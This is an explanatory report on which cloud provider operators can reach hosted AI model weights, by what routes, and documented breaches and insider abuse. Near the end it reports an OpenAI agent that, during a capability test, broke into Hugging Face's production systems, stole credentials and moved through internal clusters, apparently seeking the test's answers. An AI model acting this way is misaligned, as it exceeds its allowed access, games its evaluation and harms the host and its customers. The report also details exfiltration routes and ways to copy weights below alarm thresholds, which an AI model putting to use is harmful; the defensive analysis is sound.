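# Cloud Provider Staff and Hosted AI Models: Who Can Reach the Weights, and What Stops Them

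## Who are a cloud's privileged operators, and where do hosted model weights sit?

Cloud computing is the renting of computers over a network. Providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud build data centres, fill them with servers, and sell customers the use of those servers. Many developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are among these customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to cost, because an advanced model needs data centres holding tens of thousands of accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI), and few developers want to pay for them up front. Some run their own data centres anyway. Others have partnerships with the largest providers, as OpenAI had with Microsoft, and Anthropic with AWS and Google Cloud, when the paper appeared.

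On these machines, a developer most needs to protect the model's weights, the billions of numerical values that training adjusts until the model performs well. Someone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The American research institute RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 security and AI specialists for a study of weight theft, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief still needs the architecture (the layout of the calculations), which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. RAND counted one known leak of a leading model by 2024, arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral. No one has shown that either leak came through a cloud provider.

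A cloud provider's operators are the employees and contractors who replace failed disks, install system software, answer support tickets and investigate outages. Some have privileged access, meaning they are permitted to act on systems beneath or across customers' accounts in ways that no customer can.

### The layers of a cloud

A cloud is a stack of systems, and whoever controls one layer has a good deal of power over the layers above it. Google Cloud has published a fairly full account of its stack, last updated in June 2024, and the other large providers' stacks are broadly similar.

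The lowest layer is the building. Google designs its own data centres but also puts servers in other companies' buildings, where it adds its own cameras, metal detectors and biometric checks to the landlord's. The next layer is the hardware and its firmware, the low-level code that is stored in components such as the main board or a disk and runs before any operating system starts. Google fits its servers with Titan, a security chip it designed to identify genuine machines. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes separate cards that take over encrypting network traffic.

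Each physical server, called a host, runs a hypervisor, which is software that divides the host into several virtual machines and keeps them apart, so that each customer appears to have its own computer. Customers normally share hosts. Google spreads its customers' data over tens of thousands of near-identical machines and reserves a host for one customer only in special cases, such as when the customer rents "sole-tenant" machines.

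The control plane is the provider's management systems for creating, configuring and moving what customers rent. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes it as the interfaces through which someone can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's machines, including their security settings. Staff with access to these interfaces could therefore duplicate or reconfigure a customer's machines even if they cannot log in to them.

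Besides the hosts, the provider runs storage systems, which hold customers' files on disks elsewhere in the network, and a key management service, which stores encryption keys and uses them on request. Google runs some of its key management systems on dedicated computers, along with the software that decides which program runs on which machine. On top of these systems, the provider runs managed services, including databases, data-analysis tools and, in recent years, AI models, which customers use by sending requests over the network.

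Each layer of this stack depends on the ones below it. A virtual machine normally cannot inspect the hypervisor beneath it, so a developer can configure its own machines perfectly and still depend on the conduct of the people who run the layers beneath them.

### Why running a model exposes its weights

Data is at rest when it is stored on a disk, in transit when it moves across a network, and in use when a processor is working on it. Encryption, which scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it, protects data well in the first two states. Data in use is harder to protect because a processor needs the unencrypted values to calculate with them.

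A processor ordinarily needs unencrypted weights to run a neural network. Much of the work in each layer is a multiplication of the form *y* = *Wx*, where *x* is the layer's input, *W* is a large table of weights and *y* is the result passed to the next layer. If *W* is encrypted, ordinary multiplication yields nonsense. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on encrypted numbers, would avoid the problem in principle, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not mature enough for the scale and speed that serving a large model requires. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter essay by elsiejang1, points out that weights are also exposed during training, because they are created in working memory and exist there unprotected before anyone can encrypt them.

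After training, the developer uploads the model's weights over an encrypted connection to a storage bucket, a named container for files. The largest models of 2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, and a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes. The storage system then typically uses envelope encryption. It encrypts the file with a data key, encrypts that data key with a second key, and stores the encrypted, or "wrapped", data key next to the file. The second key stays inside the key management service. By default, the provider owns and manages these keys. A customer can instead choose a customer-managed key and set the rules for its use, but that key also stays inside the provider's system.

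When the developer starts an inference server, the machine that answers users' requests, the server requests the file from the storage system. The storage system sends the wrapped key to the key management service, which checks whether the request has permission and, if so, returns the usable data key. The storage system then decrypts the file and sends it to the server over an encrypted link. (If the developer encrypted the file before uploading it, the developer's own server requests the key instead.) No person in this chain needs to know a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that reading the weights now depends on "having authorization" rather than "knowing the key". Anyone who can obtain or grant that authorization is therefore in as good a position to read the weights as someone who has the key.

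From there the weights go into the host's main memory and across an internal connection to the accelerators, in readable form unless the developer has taken special measures. They stay in the accelerators' memory for as long as the server runs. A popular model runs more or less permanently, on many servers at once. Encryption at rest protects against a stolen disk or, as Google notes, malicious firmware on a disk, but not against someone who can read the running machine's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also mention insecure backups, which can expose the weights even if the main file is well protected.

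### Three ways of hosting a model

How many of the provider's people work close to those readable weights depends on what the developer has rented.

The developer may rent virtual machines with accelerators, singly or in clusters, and build its own service on them. Its staff then run the operating system, decide who may log in and set the rules for the keys. The provider still runs the hypervisor, everything below it, and the control plane, but normally knows rather little about what happens inside the virtual machines. Heim and colleagues write that providers have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, which may be enough to tell a large training run from other work. Providers cannot see finer details, such as the kind of training data, without direct access to the customer's code and data. This describes what providers normally see, not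 what their staff could reach if they tried.

In a managed model service, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Azure AI services, the provider runs the model and customers send it requests. AWS's *Data protection*, part of the Bedrock documentation, describes a "Model Deployment Account" for each model maker in each region, which the Bedrock team owns and operates. When a maker delivers a model, AWS copies the maker's inference and training software into that account, and the maker cannot access the account afterwards. The software cannot answer a request without the weights, so the weights must be within AWS's reach too. This arrangement helps protect users' privacy, since the maker cannot read their prompts there, but the maker must rely on AWS's account, staff and logs. AWS says that Bedrock has "zero operator access", meaning staff have no technical means to reach customer data,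 though AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes exceptions that vary by model.

A customer who adapts a model on Bedrock can encrypt the result with its own key. Bedrock must still be able to decrypt the model to run it, so according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, it creates a "grant" on that key, a standing permission to send decryption requests to the key management service.

Specialist GPU clouds, whose main business is renting out accelerators, often offer whole physical servers instead of virtual machines. On these "bare-metal" servers, the provider runs no hypervisor beneath the customer's operating system, which removes one route into the customer's memory. The provider still controls the building, the network and the firmware. It usually also has a management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that lets staff restart or reinstall the server remotely.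 RAND's examples of attacks on suppliers include firmware vulnerabilities that put millions of data-centre servers at risk and came to light through a breach of the hardware maker Gigabyte.

| Who controls | Rented virtual machines | Managed model service | Rented physical servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, hardware, firmware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Hypervisor | Provider | Provider | None, or the developer's own |
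| Operating system on the inference server | Developer | Provider | Developer |
| Logins to the inference server | Developer | Provider | Developer |

The boundary between developer and provider can also depend more on contract and trust than on technical controls. In October 2023 OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside OpenAI and "our technology partner Microsoft", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. By that account, Microsoft, the cloud provider, was one of the two organisations entitled to have the weights.

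### Who the operators are

Job titles differ between companies. Google Cloud (2020) named four groups with different access rights: customer service representatives, technical support engineers, software engineers and site reliability engineers. Adding abuse investigators and dividing the software engineers by what they build gives a workable list for any large provider.

Support engineers answer customers' tickets, which Google Cloud reports is the most common reason its staff request access to customer data. Google Cloud separately said in February 2025 that its support staff get only low-sensitivity data, such as the name of a bucket that a customer can no longer open. Some support staff work for outside firms, which Google assesses and lists publicly, so people outside Google also have some degree of access.

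Reliability engineers, who keep the services running, have much deeper access. At Google, they are generally the ones who may deploy or change the programs that run in production. To recover from an outage, engineers may use tools that reach customer data directly. According to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*, permanent membership in a powerful role invites abuse and accidents, but removing the access altogether "might not be a viable strategy" because these teams have to be able to repair what they run.

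Service developers write a particular product, such as a storage system or a model-serving system, and handle the faults that support staff cannot solve. Platform developers write the underlying hypervisor, firmware, control plane, and key management service. Either kind of developer can have considerable reach without ever logging in to a customer's machine, because a code change takes effect wherever the provider installs it. Google requires a review of production software before release partly to make it harder for one person to access user data through a program.

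Another group, security and abuse investigators, looks into customers' accounts when something seems wrong. In Google's example, detectors flag a virtual machine for mining bitcoin, and staff confirm that malware is responsible and remove it. On Bedrock, some model makers make human review of users' inputs and outputs a condition of access to their models, and AWS's *Data retention* explains that AWS's staff, not the maker's, carry it out. These reviewers read conversations, and their job doesn't require access to the weights.

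Data-centre technicians differ somewhat from the operators on this list. They replace disks and boards, so they have physical access to the hardware without needing a login to anything that runs on it.

### Five sources of danger

Google defines insider risk as the chance that a current or former employee, contractor or business partner will misuse authorised access. This definition is too narrow for a customer, since weights could leak without any disloyal employee being involved.

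The simplest case is an employee who acts alone out of curiosity, grievance or greed. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many kinds of attack, but they came to agree that insiders are a significant source of risk and that guarding against them deserves serious effort. RAND was mainly considering the AI developer's own staff. The same reasoning applies to a cloud provider's staff, except that the developer did not hire them, cannot interview them and does not see their records.

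An employee who would never steal for himself may do so for someone who pays or threatens him. RAND stresses that a recruiter does not have to reveal whom he works for, and can fit his story to the employee's convictions or present the favour as harmless paid work. He can also get the employee to break a small rule and then threaten to report it. The cases RAND cites come from espionage and the armed forces, including that of two US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 on charges of passing military information to China for bribes. These cases show that the method works on vetted people, but they are little evidence of how often anyone tries it on cloud engineers.

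An outsider may instead take over an employee's account. The logs will then show the intruder's actions as the employee's, and the employee may have no idea. RAND's example is the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which the attackers got in with a credential stolen from a subcontractor. The breach affected tens of millions of personnel records. Strong login checks and limits on what each account can do defend against this kind of attack, but demanding loyalty from staff does not.

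The provider itself may be the danger, acting on a decision by its managers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a model's owner wants to keep the weights confidential without having to trust the provider. One commercial reason is that several of the largest providers develop models themselves or have close ties to a customer's competitors. RAND describes related cases in which investors or partners use financial or legal leverage to gain access that looks legitimate. The concern rests more on incentive and opportunity than on any known theft by a cloud provider, but it still affects the choice of defences. Requiring a second employee to approve each access does little when both employees are following managers' instructions, although it will hinder a lone thief.

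The same is true when the provider is obeying a government, because the engineer who carries out the order is doing his job with every approval in place. Google says that legal demands from third parties are rare, that only its legal team can issue the justification for access in response to one, and that it tells the customer when the law permits. RAND says that governments may compel suppliers by law or reach secret agreements with them, and that organisations will find weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home.

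## What can operations staff technically reach inside a customer's environment?

An operator can reach a customer's data by nine main routes. Some give access to the memory of a running machine, where the weights are readable, and others only to encrypted files that can't be read without permission to use a key. The routes work as follows on an ordinary cloud service without confidential computing (running code in memory that the hardware shields from the host's owner).

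### Reading a running machine

The most direct route is to log in to the host. On a conventional host, an engineer with administrator rights can open a command line, list the virtual machines, look at their disks and network traffic, and use the hypervisor's tools to read their memory. If one of those machines is serving a model, the engineer can copy the weights. Platform developers and reliability engineers normally have this access because they diagnose failing hosts.

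AWS says it has removed this route from the Nitro System, the design behind its current servers. It says that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read a customer's memory, and that even its most privileged staff can use only a limited set of logged maintenance commands. AWSInsider (2024) reported that AWS includes model weights in the data its operators must be unable to reach, and that the protection extends to machines with GPUs or AWS's own AI chips. AWS (2026) says the restriction is also in its service terms, which makes it a contractual promise.

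The hypervisor allocates each virtual machine's memory and, on an ordinary host, can read all of it. Providers may use this access legitimately before repairing a host, when they move a running virtual machine elsewhere by copying its memory across the network. An operator who could start such a copy from a management tool and collect the result could obtain the memory's contents without logging in to the host. Main memory may still hold a copy of the weights after the inference software has loaded them into the accelerators. The copy in accelerator memory is harder to read because the customer's virtual machine usually controls the accelerator directly, though the host still controls the connection to it.

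Crash dumps are a less obvious route to the weights. When a program or operating system fails, it may save a copy of its memory to help engineers find the fault. A dump of one small program on the host reveals little, but a full dump of the host's memory could contain part or all of a customer's model. Dumps end up in debugging systems that may be open to many more engineers than the host was. Routine telemetry, such as measurements of temperature and memory use, contains no weights. Network troubleshooting can expose some customer data. Microsoft gives the example of a network team that records traffic on a device and accidentally sees customer data, and says that this rarely yields meaningful quantities. If the developer encrypts the connection that carries the weights, such a recording yields only scrambled data.

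### Reading the stored copy

A snapshot is a copy of a virtual disk at one moment, usually made for backup. The storage system makes the copy, so the virtual machine keeps running and its own software records nothing. Inference servers often keep the weights on a disk so they can restart quickly, and a snapshot of that disk contains the whole file. It may also contain passwords to the developer's other systems. Engineers who run the disk service can copy a disk this way, as can anyone whose control-plane permissions cover snapshots. If the disk is encrypted, they also need permission to use the key.

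A technician who pulls a disk from the storage back end gets only encrypted fragments, because large storage systems spread a file over many disks. AWS says its staff destroy or sanitise every storage medium before it leaves its data centres. According to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*, data-centre staff have no login to the online services hosted there.

The storage software can get at the weights much more easily than the technician can, because it requests the data key whenever a legitimate request for the file arrives. An operator who could make the software request the key for him would get readable weights. AWS says it prevents this with Forward Access Sessions, a mechanism by which one service proves to another that the customer authorised the operation. It also says that no "super-user key" gives its services access to a customer's resources in another service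 without the customer's "implicit authorization". The word "implicit" matters because a customer may give a service standing permissions when setting it up and then forget about them.

The key management service holds keys but not the encrypted weights, so misusing it is dangerous mainly in combination with one of the storage routes. The engineers who build and run the service are best placed to misuse it.

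### Borrowing permission

A cloud grants or refuses each request based on the identity that sent it, which may belong to a person or a program. An operator who can use a customer's identity, or a provider identity with rights in the customer's account, can make ordinary requests to copy a file, attach a disk to another machine, or change who may use a key. The operator can reach the weights if the identity's permissions cover both the file and the key. AWS says its support staff use dedicated roles that give no access to customer data, and that customers can disable these roles and see each use in their own logs. Google Cloud says several of its internal programs may share one identity, so the reliability engineers who deploy those programs can act with its permissions.

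Support tools mostly show settings, error messages and usage figures. According to Microsoft, when these are not enough on Azure, the support engineer or a colleague from the team that runs the service requests temporary extra permissions, which a manager may have to approve. If the job requires customer data and the customer has switched on Customer Lockbox, Microsoft's approval feature, the customer must also agree. Lockbox covers virtual machines, storage and OpenAI models, among other services, so Microsoft evidently expects its engineers to sometimes need customer data in each of them. For example, customers can fill a device called Data Box with files and ship it to a data centre. If the upload stalls there, a Microsoft support engineer connects to the device through a support session. Miller (2026), an independent analyst, notes in *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access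 by Microsoft* that access can still occur without a Lockbox request in an emergency, by accident or under a legal demand.

The last route is to ship code, because changed software can do anything the service it runs in has permission to do. In a model-serving system that includes reading the weights, and in a hypervisor it includes reading every customer's memory. This access may never show up as a person's action. In 2020, Google Cloud recorded exceptions in how code reached production in "deployment integrity logs", which only its own security staff could see, separate from the logs visible to customers.

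| Route | What it exposes | Who normally holds it | Are the weights within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host login | Memory, disks and traffic of every virtual machine on the host | Platform developers, reliability engineers | Yes, while the model is loaded |
| Hypervisor memory access | Memory of any virtual machine on the host | Platform developers, automated maintenance tools | Yes, while the model is loaded |
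| Crash dumps and telemetry | Whatever memory the dump captured; usage figures | Platform and service developers, network engineers | Sometimes, from a large dump; not from telemetry |
| Disk snapshots | Everything saved on the virtual disk | Disk-service engineers, anyone with snapshot permissions | Yes, if the server keeps them on disk and the reader can use the key |
| Storage back end | Encrypted fragments; whole files through the storage software | Storage engineers; technicians for the disks | Only with permission to use the key |
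| Key management service | Use of customers' keys | Key-service engineers | Only together with the encrypted file |
| Control-plane identities | Whatever the identity's permissions cover | Automated services, reliability engineers, support roles | Yes, if the permissions cover both file and key |
| Support tools | Settings and logs; customer data after escalation | Support engineers, then service engineers | Seldom at first; possibly after escalation |
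| Shipping code | Everything the changed service can read | Service and platform developers | Yes, through storage, model-serving or hypervisor code |

The hypervisor row does not apply to a developer that rents whole physical servers. Azure's "managed compute" option, despite its name, puts a model's weights on dedicated virtual machines that Microsoft says the customer manages, so the provider's staff have the same routes as with any other rented machine. In a fully managed model service, the provider's teams have all nine routes unless the provider has closed some by design.

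### What providers say about their own staff

Google's October 2020 white paper is unusually frank about who holds such access. In the staff tiers it describes, customer service representatives answered phone calls and emails, technical support engineers took the harder tickets, and software and reliability engineers together handled faults in the product itself.

The paper also listed four reasons staff might access customer data: a customer's support request, an outage or tool failure, a legal demand, and a review that Google starts itself over security, fraud, abuse or compliance concerns. The outage case matters most for weights, because engineers may then read customer data without the customer's approval, even if the customer has signed up for the right to approve access. Google said that engineers still could not bypass the list of people allowed to reach a given resource, and that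 its security team audited each access.

In the same paper, Google wrote that perfect security does not exist and that highly privileged employees "continue to pose a unique risk". It meant people who temporarily receive, or "otherwise acquire", permissions to act without oversight or justification. As a seller of cloud services, Google had little reason to exaggerate this risk, so the admission is good evidence that such permissions could exist there in 2020. Google did not say how many people held them or how often anyone misused them.

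The successor page, last updated in February 2025, keeps the four reasons but replaces the job titles with "support roles" and "engineering roles". It says highly privileged employees "pose a higher insider risk" and drops the words about acting without oversight. It also says staff can't access customer data without another person's approval, but it lists a colleague's authorisation as a condition only "if required by the tools". Another current Google Cloud page calls access by one person alone "extremely difficult". A developer planning its defences would be wise to assume that such access is extremely difficult rather than impossible.

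Microsoft says that by default its engineers have no standing access to customer content and no privileged access to the systems that run its online services. To become eligible to request access, an engineer must pass screening, complete training and get a manager's approval. Eligibility lapses unless the engineer repeats the training every year and the screening every two years. An approved request gives the engineer temporary permission for a particular task, so an Azure engineer can still reach customer data this way.

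AWS goes further, claiming zero operator access for its key management service, its virtual machines and several other products, though not for its whole cloud. Its list leaves out S3, the storage service where a developer's weight files would normally sit, but AWS presents the list as examples, so the omission proves little. AWS also acknowledges that staff may need to enter internal systems that "may store or process customer data" to fix a fault, and says it adds a further layer of control when they do.

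### When staff read prompts

In managed model services, some employees read customers' content as part of their normal work. Providers run automatic classifiers over prompts and answers to find abuse, and staff may then read the flagged conversations, which can include trade secrets or personal details. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, every Bedrock model runs on Mantle, an inference engine designed for zero operator access. Abuse reviews are an exception to that policy. The terms for these reviews depend on the provider, the model and the customer's contract, and they changed several times in 2026.

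For many Bedrock models, including Claude Opus 4.8, AWS stores no prompts or answers for review. The main exception is Anthropic's Claude Fable series. To use these models, customers must choose a setting that lets AWS keep all prompts and answers for up to 30 days and lets its staff review them, though AWS's page on abuse detection limits human review to flagged traffic. Customers are exempt if they qualify for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme that promises zero retention until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep their traffic too, for automated checks, and it plans to let them store it in their own buckets under their own keys. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, and eligible customers can ask it to keep none.

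At launch in June 2026, the Fable terms were even stricter and required customers to let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that customers had chosen Bedrock because model makers never saw their data there. AWS now says it does not share content with model makers.

Google logs prompts to its own ordinary models only when classifiers detect suspicious activity. It keeps them for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. By default, Google Cloud exempts customers that have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement from this logging, but not those on its standard online terms. In August 2026 customers on the standard terms could still request an exemption through a form, but the later version of the page does not include it. For outside models that Google classes as "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT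 Astra, it logs every prompt and answer for up to 30 days, and customers need the model maker's approval to opt out. Customers who use Claude Fable 5 through Google must also agree to share this data with Anthropic. Google does not encrypt its abuse logs with customer-managed keys, so it can still read them after a customer revokes its key.

On Azure, AI models do most of the checking for abuse, but human reviewers may see a sample of a customer's prompts and answers when the system finds signs of it. The reviewers are Microsoft employees who look up individual records with a manager's approval. Customers can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which ends human review and the storage of prompts and answers but not the automated checks. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and some advanced models have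 stricter criteria. Approved customers can check that logging is off by confirming that the "ContentLogging" setting is "false", though they must rely on Microsoft to report it accurately. The main argument for keeping reviewers is Microsoft's warning that detection may be less accurate without them. At all three providers, small customers on standard terms have the fewest ways to refuse human review.

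### How long it takes to copy a model

Suppose that an operator has found a route to the readable weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. The file is one trillion bytes, or one terabyte, which is eight trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second, copying it takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds,

or a little over 13 minutes. At 1 gigabit per second it takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes, and at 100 gigabits per second 80 seconds. Real transfers are somewhat slower, and a model stored at two bytes per parameter takes twice as long.

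Support and repair work rarely requires an employee to move anything close to a terabyte, so monitoring software can raise an alarm on volume alone, without knowing what the data is. But a 13-minute copy leaves little time for someone to read the alarm, work out that it isn't a backup and cut the connection. A thief can also stay below the alarm's threshold by copying slowly. Spread over 30 days, the copy needs only about 3 megabits per second, less than many video streams use.

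Inside the data centre, the volume of data copied is an even weaker sign of theft, because each new inference server loads the same weights file from storage when it starts. Copying the file to another machine in the same cloud can look like an ordinary start-up, and the thief can move it out later in pieces. A terabyte also fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so it matters that Microsoft locks the USB ports on the workstations its engineers use to administer its services.

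A firm limit on the speed of outgoing traffic would do more than an alarm. At 1 megabit per second, the same copy would take about 93 days. A developer can set such a limit on its own virtual machines, but the limit won't slow an operator who reads the host's memory or the storage system underneath them.

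## When have provider staff, or outsiders with provider privileges, reached customers' data?

Few public cases show anyone using these routes against a customer. The best-documented ones involve outsiders who gained privileges that only the provider should have. Cases of employees abusing their own access have mostly come out through courts or the press, with less technical detail.

### Microsoft's stolen signing key

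In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email belonging to 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts on Microsoft's hosted mail services. Investigators link the group to the Chinese government. Its victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government set up to investigate major incidents.

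The theft relied on forged tokens. When someone signs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a small piece of data that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox, so anyone who holds the key can write a valid token for any user without knowing a password. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key should not have worked for business or government mailboxes, but Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organisations, accepted tokens signed with it because of a flaw in how it checked them. The group could therefore read essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

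Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced its consumer keys by hand at the time, but stopped replacing them that year after a manual replacement contributed to a large outage. It had no alarm to warn engineers that an old key was still valid.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department paid for a premium licence that included a log of access to its mailboxes, and its analysts had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to detect unusual patterns in this log. The alert went off in mid-June 2023. It had raised false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and called Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices. It did not realise until 26 June that someone was making tokens with one of its own keys.

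Few if any of the other victims had bought the same log, and Microsoft could not supply records it had never collected for them. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the group had taken its data on 21 June. Later records showed that the group had got in on 6 June. Microsoft dated the start of the campaign to 15 May, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because Microsoft normally kept logs for only 30 days.

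Microsoft has never established how the group got the key. Its investigators drew up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key when Microsoft created it. They found no evidence of a malicious insider and considered one unlikely. In September 2023, Microsoft said publicly that the group had most probably taken the key from an April 2021 crash dump, which it reached through an engineer's account. In November, Microsoft told the Board that it had found no dump containing the key. It did not correct its public explanation until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft considered the crash-dump route plausible, but this case does not prove that anyone has used it.

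Microsoft knows that Storm-0558 was inside its corporate network between April and August 2021. It believes the group had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the group captured a token and used it to pose as a Microsoft employee. Microsoft suspects that this break-in led to the theft of the key but has no direct evidence.

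The group's history suggests that it chose such targets deliberately. Google linked the group to the attackers who broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies in 2009. Those attackers tried to find out which engineers built the companies' login systems and how the companies managed the keys those systems used. Such an attacker has reason to study a cloud provider's staff as closely as its software.

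After the intrusion, Microsoft invalidated the key, corrected the flaw, replaced its other signing keys and improved its monitoring. It also began a wider programme called the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote as a member of the Board that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its foundations. But the Board itself called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and found that other large providers already had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack. It also noted that in January 2024 Microsoft disclosed a separate intrusion by a group that the US government attributes to Russian intelligence. That group read sensitive corporate email and later got into some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems.

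No one has suggested that Storm-0558 was after model weights, but the key could also have given the group access to other applications that trusted it, including some made by other companies. Microsoft was confident that the group had used the key only on email, and believed it had limited itself to avoid detection. If so, Microsoft's defences did little to limit what the group reached.

### A master pass for every tenant

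Two years later, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to get similar power without stealing a key. The weakness was in Entra ID, the identity system for Azure and Microsoft 365, which gives each customer a "tenant", a separate directory of users and settings. He described it in *One Token to rule them all* in September 2025.

Microsoft's services use internal credentials called Actor tokens to act for a user in another service. A token lets a service act as any user in a tenant for 24 hours, during which no one can revoke it. The customer's own sign-in rules do not apply to it. Each token should work only in the tenant for which Microsoft issued it, but the Azure AD Graph API, an old interface to the directory, did not check this properly. Using a token from his own test tenant, Mollema could act as any user in his other test tenants, including a Global Admin, the role with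 the most power over a tenant. He concluded that the same method would have worked on every tenant in the world, except probably those in Microsoft's separate national clouds.

A Global Admin can grant himself rights over everything a customer runs in Azure, so an attacker could have taken over an AI developer's account and then made ordinary requests for its storage, machines and keys. He would not have needed a job at Microsoft, a stolen password or a mistake by the developer. Strict settings would not have stopped the attack, because the passes ignored them.

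Use of the flaw was also unusually hard to detect. Microsoft kept no log of the Actor tokens it issued, and the old interface did not log what anyone read through it. An intruder could have copied a tenant's list of users, its security settings and some of its disk-recovery keys without leaving a trace. Changes, however, usually appeared in the customer's audit log. They would have looked like a real administrator's work, except that the log would have shown the name of a Microsoft service, such as Exchange, next to the administrator's address. Mollema published a query that customers can use to look for this mismatch. Stealing a developer's weights would probably have required changing something first, so it would have been easier to detect than reading the directory.

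Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft corrected it worldwide three days later. On 6 August Microsoft also stopped customers' applications from obtaining Actor tokens for the old interface, and on 4 September it gave the flaw a public number, CVE-2025-55241. According to Mollema, Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records. That finding deserves some weight because Microsoft has logs that its customers lack, and it told the Commerce Department that some of its findings in the 2023 case came from such logs. But customers cannot check whether an intruder read their data without changing anything, and the finding is less reassuring because the system kept so few records.

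The fix stopped outsiders from using Actor tokens this way, but Microsoft's own services can still use them to act for customers. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 about removing such practices but, according to Mollema, did not reveal how many services still relied on them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both Microsoft cases concern identity systems. An incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets, is more relevant to weights. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out actions, had broken into the company's production systems. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models were responsible, during a test of their abilities, and brought in outside advisers to check its account of the incident.

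According to a later Hugging Face timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the intrusion lasted about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. The agent got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets. It then collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and server clusters and used them to move into several internal clusters. By then it had the kind of access a platform engineer has, and the exposed customers were Hugging Face's.

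On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that the agent had reached some internal datasets and several of its services' credentials, but it was still working out whether customers were affected. In its later timeline, it said that the only customer content involved was five datasets, which appeared to hold material for the test that the agent was taking. The agent had also read some search query records. Hugging Face said that no other customer-facing models were affected. It did not mention private models separately, but its statement about customer content would include them, so by the company's account the agent did not reach customers' private models.

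That account rests on about 17,600 actions that investigators recovered from the agent's logs on an outside server and compared with Hugging Face's own records. This is much better evidence than Microsoft had in 2023, though it covers only what the investigators could recover. Hugging Face believed that the agent had come for the test's answers, so we can learn little from its findings about whether its defences would have protected private weights from an intruder who wanted them.

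Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using software that sorts through security alerts with a language model. It closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Dataconomy (2024) reported an earlier breach at Hugging Face, in which an intruder gained access to Spaces, where customers run small AI applications, and may have seen some of the "secrets" stored there. Secrets are the passwords and access keys that an application uses to reach other systems, so a stolen secret can give an intruder access to data that Hugging Face does not hold. The company revoked the affected tokens and notified their owners by email.

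### When employees abused their access

In 2010, Google dismissed a site reliability engineer for reading users' accounts. Gawker reported that his targets included teenagers he knew. Google confirmed the dismissal and promised to spend much more time auditing its logs, but said a limited number of people would always need access to run its systems. The victims were users of Google's consumer services, not cloud customers, but the case is still relevant because the engineer held one of the jobs with the deepest access and misused it for personal reasons that a background check would have been unlikely to reveal.

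The worst recent case happened at Opexus, a Washington company that hosts data for more than 45 US government agencies. In February 2025, it dismissed the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter over a video call. It cut off Sohaib's access during the call but not Muneeb's. Information Age's *Double trouble* reports that Muneeb spent the next 56 minutes blocking changes to databases, deleting the databases and destroying logs. He deleted about 96 government databases, including investigation files and systems for handling Freedom of Information Act requests. Sims's *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* reports that he also took tax information on more than 450 people and 1,805 files from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of discrimination at work.

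The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) charged the brothers with conspiring to steal and destroy government information between 18 and 25 February 2025, after their dismissal. Information Age reports that Muneeb had earlier persuaded Sohaib to look up the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the Commission, then used it to get into that person's email. A single employee with permission to search the database could retrieve the password because it was stored in readable form.

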